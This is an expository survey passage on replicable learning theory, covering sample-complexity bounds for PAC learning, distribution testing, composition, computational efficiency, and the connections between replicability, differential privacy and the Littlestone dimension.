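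Balls would be the ideal cells, but they leave gaps. Novaga and Song (2026) show in *Asymptotic isoperimetry for parallelohedra* that, among convex cells that fill space by translation, the smallest possible surface area approaches √2 times that of a ball of equal volume as the dimension grows. Earlier constructions guaranteed only a factor of 2. The factor of √2 does not translate directly into sample sizes, because an estimator has to limit the diameter of its cells, not their volume. But the result suggests that good shapes are common, since assigning each point in space to the nearest point of a typical lattice (a regular grid of points, not necessarily at right angles) produces cells close to the optimum.

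The difficult step is finding the nearest lattice point, because known algorithms for good lattices take time exponential in N. The best fast method from Hopkins and colleagues uses a lattice by Daniele Micciancio. It improves on plain cubes only by a factor of order log N/log log N, which is about 3 for N = 100, whereas the best cells improve on cubes by a factor of order N. A polynomial-time estimator with a substantially smaller sample would also yield a better fast tiling, and finding such a tiling has been an open problem since Micciancio posed it in 2004.

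A laboratory could get around this obstacle by building a large decision tree for one lattice. This takes exponential time but only has to be done once, and the laboratory can then round every later estimate in polynomial time. An epidemiologist who only has to decide whether each disease is common or rare could also get around it by choosing which tests to run based on earlier results. Clear cases then need few tests, and a polynomial-time algorithm needs only about as many individual tests as the best joint rounding.

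### Finite hypothesis classes

Suppose a class contains M hypotheses and one of them labels every email correctly. An ordinary learner needs on the order of (log M + log(1/δ))/ε examples to have error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. How many more examples a replicable learner needs remained an open question until October 2026.

Bun and colleagues gave a general replicable learner whose sample size grows with (log M)². They also gave a nearly matching lower bound for agnostic learning, where no hypothesis need be perfect. For classes with a perfect hypothesis, no known lower bound exceeded the one for ordinary, non-replicable learning until February 2026, when *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* gave one close to (log M)^{3/2}/ε.

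The hard class in that paper uses d circles with k points each, all equally likely. A hypothesis picks one half of every circle and labels its points 1, so there are kᵈ hypotheses. Turning each half by at most one point gives a neighbouring hypothesis. A small sample seldom contains any of the few points on a given circle whose labels change, so the learner usually cannot tell the two apart. With a good fixed seed, most such neighbours therefore share a canonical output. The paper treats the hypotheses as nodes of a network and shows that if random steps between neighbours rarely leave a set, that set must be very large. A very large set of hypotheses must therefore share one canonical output, but two hypotheses in that set differ too much for any single output to be accurate for both.

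A learner designed for the same class needs only about (log M)^{3/2}/(ρε) examples. The paper cautiously conjectured that a sample size that grows as 1/ρ would be enough for every finite class, and left open whether the exponent of log M is 3/2 or 2 in general.

The answer depends on whether the learner knows the marginal, which is the distribution of the emails without their labels. A learner that knows the marginal knows how often every possible email occurs and has to find out only how to label it. PAC learning normally assumes an unknown marginal, so one learner must work for all of them. For this case *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning* proves that the worst class of at most M hypotheses requires

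$$\Theta\!\left(\frac1\varepsilon\left[\Big(\frac{\log M}{\rho}\Big)^{2}+\log\frac1\delta\right]\right)$$

examples, for ε up to 1/16 and for δ and ρ up to 10⁻⁴. The exponent is 2, and the conjecture about 1/ρ is false.

The lower bound uses one common email and d rare ones. The i-th rare email occurs with probability 8εtᵢ², where tᵢ is a number between −1 and 1, and its label is 1 if tᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise. As tᵢ falls from positive to negative, the email's probability shrinks to zero and then grows again with the opposite label. The distribution of the data therefore changes continuously, as with the coin, even though the correct label jumps. The permitted values of t₁, …, t_d fill a d-dimensional ball, and n examples determine a position in it to within about 1/√(εn) in any direction. An accurate learner's cells have a radius of constant size, so the earlier boundary calculation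 gives n ≈ d²/(ερ²). There are 2ᵈ ways to label the rare emails, so d is proportional to log M.

The matching learner weights each hypothesis by its number of errors on the sample. The weight falls smoothly from 1 at no errors to 0 at a cut-off of nε/2 errors. The learner then uses these weights to pick a hypothesis by correlated sampling. The cut-off keeps the choice accurate, and because the decline is smooth, the weights stay similar from one sample to the next.

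If the learner knows the marginal, tᵢ cannot drift through zero unnoticed, and replicability becomes cheaper. The paper's learner uses half of its data to find a hypothesis g that makes no mistakes on the sample. It can compute exactly how often any other hypothesis disagrees with g, so it needs the second half only to correct for emails that g itself gets wrong. Since such emails are rare, the correction varies little between samples. The total is at most of order

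$$\frac{(1+\log M)^{3/2}/\rho+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With ε = 0.05 and δ = ρ = 10⁻⁴, the three formulas give these figures, ignoring constants:

| Learner | M = 1,000 | M = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Not replicable | 320 | 460 |
| Replicable, known marginal | 4.4 million | 11 million |
| Replicable, unknown marginal | 95 billion | 380 billion |

Including the constants raises the number of examples needed even further. For M = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and a much less demanding ρ of 0.01, the explicit formula for the unknown-marginal learner gives 1.25 billion examples. These figures are for the worst case, and a particular class of the same size may need far fewer.

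With a known marginal, the required sample size eventually grows only logarithmically in 1/ρ. Once ρ is below 1/(16M²), the worst-case rate is (M log(1/ρ) + log(1/δ))/ε, so halving ρ adds a fixed number of examples, of order M/ε, where it would otherwise double the sample. Small finite classes have gaps between their hypotheses, which enough data can resolve. The exact rate for values of ρ between these two regimes is still open.

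### Testing a distribution

Some problems need less than the 1/ρ² of the coin. Suppose a program is supposed to draw numbers from 1 to n with equal probability, and a tester must tell from its output whether it does, or whether its distribution is at total variation distance ε or more from uniform. Ordinary uniformity tests need on the order of √n/ε² draws. Any test can be made replicable by running it many times and treating its verdicts as tosses of a coin, but this multiplies the sample by about 1/ρ². Liu (2024), in *Replicable Uniformity Testing*, brought the factor down to nearly 1/ρ when n is large. The full rate, without logarithmic factors, is

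$$\frac{\sqrt n}{\varepsilon^2\rho}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\rho^2}.$$

For n = 1,000,000, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, an ordinary test takes about 100,000 draws, the replicable test takes 11 million, and the method that goes through coins takes a billion. The second term is larger only if n is below 1/ρ², which is 10,000 here.

Counting collisions, or pairs of draws that show the same number, suggests where the two terms come from. The uniform distribution produces about m²/(2n) collisions in m draws, with a fluctuation of order m/√n. A distribution at distance ε from uniform produces at least about 2ε²m²/n more. This excess grows as m² and the fluctuation as m, so their ratio grows in proportion to m, rather than √m as for the coin. Keeping the fluctuation to a fraction ρ of the excess takes about √n/(ε²ρ) draws. Slightly uneven distributions have a further fluctuation of order εm^{3/2}/n, and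 keeping that to a fraction ρ of the excess takes about 1/(ε²ρ²) draws. This rough calculation covers only distributions whose probabilities are all near 1/n.

Liu's lower bound applied only to symmetric testers, whose verdict does not change when the numbers are renamed. This restriction avoids a difficulty. As with the coin, if the distribution moves gradually from uniform to a distant one, at some point the tester accepts about half of the time. But there are very many equally hard distributions at that point, one for each choice of which numbers are too frequent. A tester without this symmetry could in principle always accept half of them and always reject the other half, which would make it perfectly replicable on them.

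Two papers removed the restriction in 2025. *Replicable Distribution Testing* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) uses a random walk in which each step goes from one sample to another that could have come from the same hard distribution. A reasonably replicable tester's output rarely changes along a short walk. But after even a short walk, the sample barely depends on the starting distribution, so the tester must accept nearly all of the hard distributions with about the same probability.

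Aamand and colleagues show instead that any replicable tester for a property that does not depend on the elements' names can be converted into a symmetric one with the same accuracy, replicability and sample size. The converted tester computes a number from the sample and compares it with a random threshold between 0 and 1. Any tester can be put in this form by using the share of seeds with which it accepts the sample as the number. If two samples have shares of 0.70 and 0.72, the new tester gives them different answers for only 2% of thresholds, while the original must do so for at least 2% of its seeds. *Replicable Composition* has since extended the symmetry result from yes-or-no tests to every symmetric problem.

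The same rates hold for identity testing, the problem of deciding whether a distribution equals a known one. Uniformity testing is a special case, so its lower bound applies. The upper bound follows from a standard reduction that makes the known distribution uniform by splitting each item into a number of items proportional to its known probability.

Closeness testing compares two unknown distributions, and both 2025 papers find the same rate for it, again without logarithmic factors:

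$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\Big(\frac{n\varepsilon}{\rho}\Big)^{2/3}+\frac{\sqrt n}{\rho}+\frac{1}{\rho^2}\right].$$

Diakonikolas and colleagues observe that replacing 1/ρ with √log(1/δ) in these formulas gives exactly the known number of samples that an ordinary test needs to err with probability at most δ. Nobody has found a general conversion between the two kinds of test that would explain this.

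If the tester may stop early, replicability can add less to the cost than accuracy does. On average, the uniformity test of Aamand and colleagues needs on the order of

$$\frac1\rho\left(\frac{\sqrt n}{\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right)+\frac{\sqrt n}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac1\delta$$

draws. For n = 1,000,000 and ε = ρ = δ = 0.1, the part that depends on ρ comes to about 101,000. The other part, which is what it costs to make an ordinary test reliable by repeating it, comes to about 230,000.

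### Solving k problems together

A study usually reports many results, and a second team would like to match all of them. If k unrelated problems each have a replicable algorithm that uses n examples, with ρ = 0.01 and k = 20, two runs differ on at least one problem with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. To bring this back to 1%, each algorithm must run at about ρ/20, which takes 400 times as many examples. All the algorithms can use the same sample, so this simple approach needs about nk² examples in total. Another method uses differential privacy, which limits how much one record can influence the output. It needs about n²k examples, which is fewer only if n is smaller than k.

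*Replicable Composition* reduces the number of examples needed to close to nk when ρ is constant. With n = 1,000 and k = 20, nk is 20,000, while the naive method needs 400,000 examples. For general ρ, the number needed is about nk/ρ², times logarithmic factors. A tighter analysis of the naive method could not achieve this, because its disagreements are independent when the problems are independent.

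The new method first converts each of the k algorithms into a perfectly generalising one. For each distribution of the data, such an algorithm has a fixed reference distribution over outputs. On nearly every sample, its output probabilities match the reference up to a factor of $e^{\pm c}$ and a tiny additive error. When all k algorithms run on one sample, the exponents partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so the total is about c√k instead of ck. Setting c = ρ/√k keeps the total near ρ, and each conversion then needs about n/c² = nk/ρ² examples. Finally, correlated sampling with the shared seed selects all k answers in one draw. Two runs therefore usually match on every answer, but when they don't, they may differ on several at once.

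Correlated sampling can make this slow, since with k yes-or-no problems it may have to search through 2ᵏ possible lists of answers.

The method also needs all k problems in advance. In an adaptive study, each problem may depend on earlier answers, so the algorithm must solve one before it sees the next. It therefore cannot make its disagreements between runs coincide, and they accumulate as in the naive method. The paper proves that on the order of nk² examples are then necessary. Knowing all the problems beforehand thus reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about k.

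### Running time

The algorithms that need the fewest examples are often too slow to run. *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning* analyzes this trade-off for a learner that must label d points and does not know the marginal distribution. The learner divides the points into blocks of s and treats each block separately. It needs about d³/(sερ²) examples, and its running time contains a factor exponential in s. A single block of all d points achieves the optimal sample size of d²/(ερ²) but takes exponential time. Blocks of about log d points take polynomial time but reduce the sample size by only a factor of log d compared with handling each point alone, much like the fast lattice for estimating means. No learner that labels each block from that block's examples alone can improve on this trade-off, but one that combines information across blocks might.

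It was unclear whether any fast replicable learner existed for parities. Gaussian elimination learns parities on d-bit strings quickly and is replicable when the strings are uniformly random, but not under every distribution. Kalavasis and colleagues made partial progress with a replicable learner for distributions in which a small number ℓ of yes-or-no questions about single bits determine the probability of any string. Its running time and sample size grow like $(m\ell)^{\ell}$, where m is polynomial in d, so it runs in polynomial time when ℓ is constant.

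In 2026 *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* gave the first polynomial-time replicable learner that works for every distribution. The paper first identifies the obstacle, which is that two samples from the same distribution can have different spans. A sample's span is the set of strings that one can build by adding its strings bit by bit, without carrying. Suppose that almost all strings come uniformly from some span V, and one string u outside V appears with probability 1/m, where m is the sample size. A sample misses u with probability (1 − 1/m)ᵐ ≈ 0.37, so two samples have different spans about 47% of the time. Choosing the sample size at random does not help, because for some distributions two samples of any size up to $2^{\sqrt d-1}$ almost never have the same span.

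The learner therefore looks for a span that many separate groups of strings in the sample generate. It goes through the sample and collects every string that it cannot build from those already collected. It sets this group aside and repeats the process on the remaining strings until none are left. Then it counts how many groups have each span. In the example, u usually appears in the sample at most twice, so it can belong to at most two groups, whereas many groups have span V. The learner keeps the spans whose count exceeds a shared random threshold and returns the largest of them. Both teams almost always get V, which omits only the rare string u.

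The paper proves that this works in general. With probability at least 1 − δ, the counts from two samples of size m differ by less than $3\sqrt{m\ln(1/\delta)}$ for all spans at once, so a threshold drawn from a much wider range seldom falls between them. To learn a parity, the learner appends the label to each string as an extra bit, finds a replicable span of the longer strings, and finds the parities that fit every example in that span. Both teams obtain the same set of parities and use the shared seed to select one. If no parity fits, the learner reports failure replicably, as the definition requires even for distributions that no parity describes. The learner cannot handle noisy labels, but finding the best parity for arbitrary labels is NP-hard even without replicability.

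This result separates replicable learning from statistical queries. rSTAT converts every efficient statistical-query algorithm into an efficient replicable one, but the converse fails because efficient statistical-query algorithms cannot learn parities. Until 2026, the only efficient replicable learners for problems that statistical queries cannot solve efficiently worked on restricted distributions, so they did not meet the full definition.

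The relation between replicable and online learning also depends on running time. An online learner receives examples one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose, and must predict each label before seeing it. With unlimited computing time, a class can be learned replicably exactly when it can be learned online, which is when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this equivalence does not hold for efficient algorithms if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

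Avrim Blum constructed a class, based on long sequences of strings, that a replicable learner can learn efficiently but an online learner cannot. From any string in the sequence, it is easy to compute all later strings and their labels, but hard to compute the earlier ones. A replicable learner can use a replicable quantile estimate to pick a string near the beginning of the sequence, then compute the labels of nearly everything that will appear. In the online setting, an adversary presents the sequence backwards, so that each new label is one the learner cannot efficiently predict.

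## Differential privacy and the limits of replicable learning

Differential privacy, like replicability, limits how much an algorithm's output can depend on individual examples, but its purpose is to protect the people whose data the algorithm uses. The two properties differ substantially, but Bun and colleagues show how to convert an algorithm with one into an algorithm with the other for a broad range of problems. Results about privacy therefore also show which hypothesis classes can be learned replicably at all.

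### One record or a whole sample

Call two datasets neighbours if they have the same size and differ in one record. In what follows, ε and δ measure privacy, α is the permitted error of a hypothesis, and β is the permitted probability of failure. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours S and S′ and every set O of outputs,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in O]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in O]+\delta .$$

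Both datasets are fixed, so the probability comes only from A's random choices. If ε = 0.1 and δ is negligible, an outcome with probability 20% on one dataset has probability at most 22.1% on any neighbour, so someone who sees the output learns little about whether a particular email was in the data. With n records, δ has to be far below 1/n, because a program that publishes one randomly chosen record satisfies the formula with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

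Many private algorithms work by adding noise. Changing one of n emails changes the share that contains "prize" by at most 1/n, and random noise of typical size 1/(εn), drawn from a Laplace distribution, hides that change. For 1,060 emails and ε = 0.1, the noise is about 0.009, which is small compared with a tolerance of 0.05. But the result is far from replicable. Even if two teams add the same noise, they report the same share only if their samples contain equally many "prize" emails, which happens about 2% of the time when the true share is 30%.

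A replicable algorithm can also fail to be private. For example, any replicable program can be modified to print the entire sample if the first half consists of copies of one email and the second half of copies of another. For n i.i.d. examples from any distribution, this happens with probability at most 4/2ⁿ, so the modified program remains replicable. But on such a dataset, changing a single email always changes the output, which violates differential privacy.

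| | Differential privacy | ρ-replicability |
|---|---|---|
| What changes between runs | One record | The whole sample |
| Data covered | Every pair of neighbouring datasets | Independent i.i.d. samples from one distribution |
| What must agree | The distributions of outputs, approximately | The outputs themselves, exactly, with probability at least 1 − ρ |
| Random choices | Secret | Shared |

Applying the privacy guarantee once for each record does not account for the difference in the first row, because replacing all n records multiplies ε by n. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.1, the resulting bound allows probabilities to change by a factor of $e^{100}$.

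### From replicable to private

A replicable algorithm can be made private by voting. The conversion splits a large dataset into separate blocks, runs the algorithm on every block with the same seed, and counts how often each output appears. Each record is in only one block, so changing it changes at most one vote. A private selection rule then picks an output with nearly the most votes. For example, if 180 of 200 blocks return the "prize" filter, it leads every other output by at least 160 votes. Random noise of about ten votes hides the effect of any one record but almost never overturns that lead.

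Since a single seed might lack a reliable canonical output, the method tries several. For a 0.01-replicable algorithm, at most 10% of seeds have this fault, so three random seeds all have it with probability at most 0.001. An algorithm that needs n examples becomes an (ε, δ)-private one that needs on the order of

$$n\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)\,\log(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon}+\log^2\frac1\beta\right)$$

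examples. The conversion is also fast if the original algorithm is. The seeds can be public, because only the noise in the vote has to stay secret.

Ghazi and colleagues devised this vote for groups of users. Each user's data forms a block, and the guarantee, called user-level privacy, covers a change to all of one user's records. The number of users required grows with log(1/δ)/ε, which is about 14 for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ignoring constants. Ghazi and colleagues showed that any class with a record-level private PAC learner also has a user-level one, and asked whether the same holds for other problems. Bun and colleagues proved that it does for every problem with finitely many possible outputs. If the record-level algorithm needs n examples, each user needs on the order of n² log(1/β) examples.

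### From private to replicable

The opposite conversion begins with a private algorithm A that needs n examples. It collects a much larger sample of m examples and runs A on n of them, chosen at random. The result is as accurate as before, because a random part of an i.i.d. sample is itself i.i.d. But a given record now affects the output only if it is chosen, which has probability n/m, so ε shrinks by roughly this factor. The sample is large enough once the new ε is at most

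$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{8m\ln(1/\rho)}} .$$

The next step uses two other notions of stability, max-information and perfect generalisation. An algorithm has low max-information if no event is much more likely when its output is paired with its own sample than with an independent one. Perfect generalisation, also used for solving k problems together, means that the algorithm's output distribution is close to the same reference distribution for almost every sample. Low max-information implies a one-sided form of perfect generalisation, which is enough here.

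An algorithm that is private at the reduced ε has low max-information. Changing one record changes the logarithm of an output's probability by at most about ε. Changing m records could change it by as much as mε, but when the records are random and independent, the changes partly cancel and typically total about ε√m, which is of order ρ at the reduced ε. Both teams' output distributions are then close to the same reference distribution, so correlated sampling with the shared seed makes the teams choose the same output except with probability of order ρ.

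The noisy share of "prize" emails shows why ε must be so small. The shares in two samples of n emails typically differ by about 1/√n, and noise of size 1/(εn) masks this difference only if ε is well below 1/√n. At ε = ρ/√n the noise has size 1/(ρ√n), and keeping it within a tolerance τ takes about 1/(ρ²τ²) emails, the same rate as for rSTAT.

In general, converting a differentially private algorithm that uses n examples into a replicable one takes about n²/ρ² examples, up to logarithmic factors. For n = 1,000 and ε = ρ = 0.1, the condition on ε requires about 20 million examples, and the resulting replicability parameter is guaranteed only to be at most a constant multiple of 0.1. The private algorithm's δ must also be at most of order 1/n³ for a fixed ρ.

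This conversion uses correlated sampling, so it needs a finite set of outputs. Kalavasis and colleagues describe another conversion, for PAC learning, that also covers countably infinite domains. However, their conversion only shows that a replicable learner exists. It may not be computable in general, and it can require a number of examples given by an exponential tower (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height grows with n.

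Correlated sampling does not change the output distribution on any fixed dataset, so the converted algorithm is still private while its seed is secret. Once the seed is public, the output is a deterministic function of the data and the privacy guarantee no longer applies. A team that publishes the seed so that others can verify its result therefore loses the guarantee, unless it adds a vote with secret noise.

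Converting a private algorithm into a replicable one and then back into a private one can also strengthen its privacy guarantee, for example by reducing δ from $1/n^{10}$ to something exponentially small. For fixed ε and β, this takes a sample of order n² log(1/δ), where δ is the new value. Running the original algorithm on a random part of a larger sample lowers ε but cannot reduce δ this much.

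### Why thresholds are impossible

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. A class has an ordinary PAC learner exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Replicable learning requires more. For example, the class of thresholds on the real line has a PAC learner but no replicable learner. The threshold at t labels a number x as 1 if x > t and as 0 otherwise. The VC dimension of this class is 1, because no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0.

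An ordinary learner can return the largest example labelled 0. Its error exceeds α only if the sample contains no example from the interval of probability α just below the true threshold. For α = 0.05, 90 examples bring the chance of this below 1%.

Replicability also takes few examples when the distribution is convenient. If the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, two teams with 2,000 examples each find thresholds that differ by about 0.0005 on average. If they round these to the midpoints of the same randomly shifted grid, with cells 0.05 wide, their results are equal about 99% of the time, and the error stays below 0.05. But another distribution may put all its numbers inside one cell. The rounded threshold may then fall to one side of all the numbers and give them the same label. A finer grid has the same problem with a more tightly clustered distribution.

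A learner could instead ignore the numerical values and use only the order of the examples. It then gives all numbers between two neighbouring examples the same label. An accurate hypothesis must label most low numbers 0 and most high numbers 1, so its label has to change at one of the examples. Two independent samples from a continuous distribution have no example in common, so two accurate hypotheses change labels at different places and are never equal, even when both runs use the same seed.

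*Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) extends the argument to private learners that also use the numbers' values. Its proof uses Ramsey's theorem to show that any large enough set of numbers contains a large subset on which the learner behaves almost as if it used only their order. Since any replicable learner can be converted into a private one, thresholds have no replicable learner either.

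The impossibility result requires a line that can be divided infinitely finely. 64-bit numbers allow only finitely many thresholds, and every finite class has a replicable learner. But the required sample size grows without bound as the line is divided more finely. Hopkins and colleagues show that a finite sample is enough even on the whole line if the two hypotheses are allowed to disagree slightly. Their learner estimates quantiles of the data and selects a good one as its threshold.

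### The Littlestone dimension

The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on an online learner. For thresholds, the adversary starts by asking about the number 1/2. Whatever the learner predicts, the adversary declares the opposite label. The threshold could still be anywhere in one half of the interval from 0 to 1, so the adversary asks about the midpoint of that half, and so on. After ten rounds the learner has made ten mistakes, and some threshold still agrees with all ten labels.

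The adversary's questions form a tree in which each label leads to a further question. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path agrees with some hypothesis. *On Computable Online Learning* (2023) notes that a class containing 2ⁿ thresholds has Littlestone dimension at least n. The class of all thresholds on the line has infinite Littlestone dimension, although its VC dimension is 1.

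A theorem by Saharon Shelah, which the 2018 paper restates for learning, shows that a class of Littlestone dimension at least d contains about log d thresholds. This means the class has about log d hypotheses that label as many points like cut-offs on a line. A class with infinite Littlestone dimension therefore contains arbitrarily long sequences of thresholds, so it has no replicable learner. *Stability and List-Replicability for Agnostic Learners* (2025) uses the same reduction to thresholds to rule out list-replicable learners, which share no seed and may choose from a short list of outputs.

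Conversely, a finite Littlestone dimension is enough for replicable learning. For a class of dimension d, an algorithm by Ghazi and co-workers turns each sample into a list of accurate hypotheses. The lists vary from sample to sample, but one fixed hypothesis appears with probability of order 1/d. Bun and colleagues produce many such lists and replicably select a hypothesis that appears often. Their bound on the number of examples, up to logarithmic factors, is $d^{12}/(\alpha^2\rho^2)$. At d = 10, $d^{12}$ is already a trillion, so the theorem shows that replicable learning is possible but does not make it practical.

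### A task that cryptography makes hard

Some tasks have a fast private algorithm but, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no fast replicable one. The example by Bun and colleagues uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. In the Goldwasser–Micali system, the public key consists of two numbers, the product N of two secret primes and a suitable number x. To encrypt the bit 0, one squares a random number that shares no factor with N and takes the remainder after division by N. To encrypt 1, one multiplies the square by x before taking the remainder.

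With the toy key N = 21 and x = 5, the encryptions of 0 are 1, 4 and 16, and those of 1 are 5, 17 and 20. For large enough N, cryptographers know of no efficient way to tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 without the prime factors of N. Yet anyone can turn an encryption into a random encryption of the same bit by multiplying it by a random square.

The task is to take a sample of encryptions of one unknown bit and return any encryption of that bit. Returning an example from the sample would be correct but would reveal a record. The private algorithm first adds 1/ε encryptions each of 0 and 1 to the sample, then picks one encryption at random from the enlarged sample and re-randomises it. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, it adds ten encryptions of each bit, so it picks one of the ten wrong ones with probability 10/1,020, or about 1%.

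A replicable algorithm would have to return the same encryption for nearly every sample, say 4 whenever the bit is 0, so an attacker could use a fast one to break the encryption. The attacker re-randomises an unknown encryption many times to make one sample and encrypts 0 many times to make another. They then run the algorithm on both samples with the same seed and guess 0 if the outputs are equal and 1 otherwise. If the unknown bit is 0, both samples come from the same distribution, so the outputs differ with probability at most ρ. If it is 1, the outputs can be equal only if at least one is wrong, which has probability at most 2β. For ρ = β = 0.01, the guess is right at least 98% of the time in either case.

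The obstacle is purely computational. With unlimited time, a single example is enough, because the algorithm can factor N, decrypt the example and return the smallest encryption of that bit. In the toy system, the smallest encryption is 1 or 5, depending on the bit.

Such a gap requires some cryptographic assumption, because without one-way functions, correlated sampling would always be fast, and so would the conversion from private to replicable algorithms. Kalavasis and colleagues describe one-way functions as sufficient for the gap, but their proof uses a stronger assumption, public-key encryption that permits re-randomisation. According to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*, it is still open whether one-way functions are enough.

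The gap does not affect every hard problem, since parities have both fast private and fast replicable learners. The parity result also implies that, if randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve all problems in NP, no general, efficient conversion from replicability to pure differential privacy (δ = 0) can preserve how the sample size depends on the failure probability, even for classes that have efficient pure private learners.

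### How much more data replicability needs

The conversion from private to replicable learning roughly squares the number of examples needed, and Bun and colleagues show that no conversion can do substantially better in general. Their example is estimating the frequencies of d independent yes-or-no traits, each to within a small constant error. Ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors, this takes log d examples without any stability requirement, √d with differential privacy and d with replicability. For 10,000 traits, that is about 9, 100 and 10,000 examples.

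The proof measures how strongly the estimates correlate with chance deviations in the sample. If a trait happens to be slightly too common among the m examples, an accurate algorithm tends to overestimate its frequency slightly. With few examples, this correlation, summed over all traits, must be at least about d. Privacy limits the correlation with each example to about √d, so the total over m examples is at most about m√d. Therefore, m must be at least about √d.

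For a replicable algorithm, the comparison is with an entirely fresh sample. The output is nearly always the same as it would have been on another sample, so its correlation with the original sample is nearly that with an independent one, which is only about √(dm). This correlation has to reach d, so m must be at least about d. The published proof first converts the replicable algorithm into a perfectly generalising one, because otherwise the few runs in which the two outputs disagree could account for most of the correlation.

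### How many random bits stability needs

Both properties require random choices for any non-trivial problem. Hopkins and Moran (2025), in *The Role of Randomness in Stability*, determine how many random bits replicability takes. Let η be the best probability of agreement that a deterministic algorithm for a problem can guarantee on every distribution. It is at most 1/2 for any non-trivial problem. The number of shared bits needed to raise agreement above 1/2 is then log₂(1/η), to within one bit, and ρ-replicability takes at most

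$$\left\lceil \log_2\frac1\eta+\log_2\frac1\rho\right\rceil$$

bits. For the problem of deciding which way a coin leans, η = 1/2. Eight bits are therefore enough for ρ = 0.01, close to the lower bound of six from the earlier argument about seeds.

The construction looks for heavy hitters among the deterministic algorithm's outputs, but uses the seed to choose the cut-off from only about 1/(ηρ) closely spaced values just below η. The new algorithm returns the first output, in a fixed order, whose estimated frequency exceeds the cut-off. Fewer than about 1/η outputs are frequent enough to come near a cut-off, and each is too close to at most one, so at most a fraction ρ of the cut-offs are likely to make two runs disagree. For the coin at ρ = 0.01, there are about 200 cut-offs, so eight bits are enough to choose one.

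For PAC learning at a given error α, a bounded number of random bits is enough exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. Hopkins and Moran prove this even for agnostic learning. If the dimension is infinite, as for thresholds on the line, no replicable or private learner can guarantee an error below 1/2, the error of random guessing, on every distribution.

Private algorithms can also use few random bits, about log₂(1/η) + log₂(1/ε) + log₂(1/δ), but they then need more data. Existing systems can use far more bits. Hopkins and Moran cite an estimate that the US Census needed over 90 terabytes of random bits for its private statistics. The algorithm must supply this randomness itself rather than rely on the randomness of the sample, because privacy must hold for any fixed dataset, including one that an attacker has partly written.

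Reducing the number of shared random bits can require many more examples. The agnostic learner by Hopkins and Moran uses poly(d) shared bits, where d is the Littlestone dimension, plus a term that grows with the VC dimension and log(1/α), but its sample size is exponential in poly(d). The methods that need fewer examples use correlated sampling, and their seeds grow with the number of hypotheses. Whether one replicable learner can keep both the seed and the sample small is an open question.

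## Other versions of the definition

In the definition of ρ-replicability, two runs share a seed and must produce identical hypotheses, and each run is a single step from sample to output. Some researchers have dropped the shared seed, because teams do not always have one. Others have relaxed the requirement of identical hypotheses, because some simple classes cannot be learned under it. Still others have adapted the definition to programs that make a long series of decisions and gather data as they go.

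### Without a shared seed

Two teams may lack a common seed because they work far apart or because nobody recorded the randomness, as Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and stability in learning*, point out. Global stability, which Bun, Livni and Moran (2020), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, introduced as a step towards private learning, does not need one. An algorithm is η-globally stable if for every distribution D there is a fixed hypothesis $h_D$ with

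$$\Pr_S\big[A(S)=h_D\big]\;\ge\;\eta .$$

Each run makes its own random choices. At η = 0.1, the definition guarantees only that both runs return $h_D$ with probability 1%.

Even a small η limits overfitting. Suppose the learner always returns a hypothesis that is correct on all n examples in its sample, and let α be the risk of $h_D$. The learner can return $h_D$ only when $h_D$ is correct on the whole sample, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. So η is at most $(1-\alpha)^n\le e^{-\alpha n}$, and therefore α is at most ln(1/η)/n. For η = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the risk of $h_D$ is below 0.5%.

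Amplification can bring ρ-replicability arbitrarily close to certainty, but Chase and colleagues prove that it cannot do the same for global stability. For the class of all labellings of d points, no accurate learner can guarantee an η more than a vanishing amount above 1/d. With 100 points, the limit is about 1%, regardless of sample size.

They therefore propose list replicability, which allows several outputs but requires near-certainty that a run returns one of them. For every distribution there must be hypotheses $h_1,\dots,h_L$, each with risk at most α, such that

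$$\Pr_S\big[A(S)\in\{h_1,\dots,h_L\}\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta .$$

The sample size may grow as α and δ shrink, but L must stay the same. The smallest possible L is the list number of the class, and the upper limit on global stability is exactly 1/L for this smallest L.

One direction of this theorem is immediate, because some entry of the list appears with probability at least (1 − δ)/L. For the other direction, suppose a learner returns some accurate hypothesis with probability 0.31 on every distribution. At most three hypotheses can have probability above 1/4. A new learner runs the old one on many separate batches, keeps the hypotheses that appear in more than 28% of them, and returns one whose error on fresh data is low. With enough batches, it practically always returns one of the three. A stability of 0.31 can therefore be raised arbitrarily close to 1/3. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning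 of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) refines the theorem for a fixed error, where the list learner may have three times the error of the stable learner it comes from.

The learner for all labellings of d points shows how a list can stay short. Ten points have 1,024 labellings, but the learner almost always outputs one of the same ten. It picks a small random cut-off, copies the observed label of every point whose frequency in the sample exceeds the cut-off, and labels every other point 1. If the points are numbered from most to least frequent, each of the ten labellings is correct on the first j points and 1 on the rest, for some j from 1 to 10. Two points of similar frequency may swap places in a sample, but the cut-off rarely falls between them.

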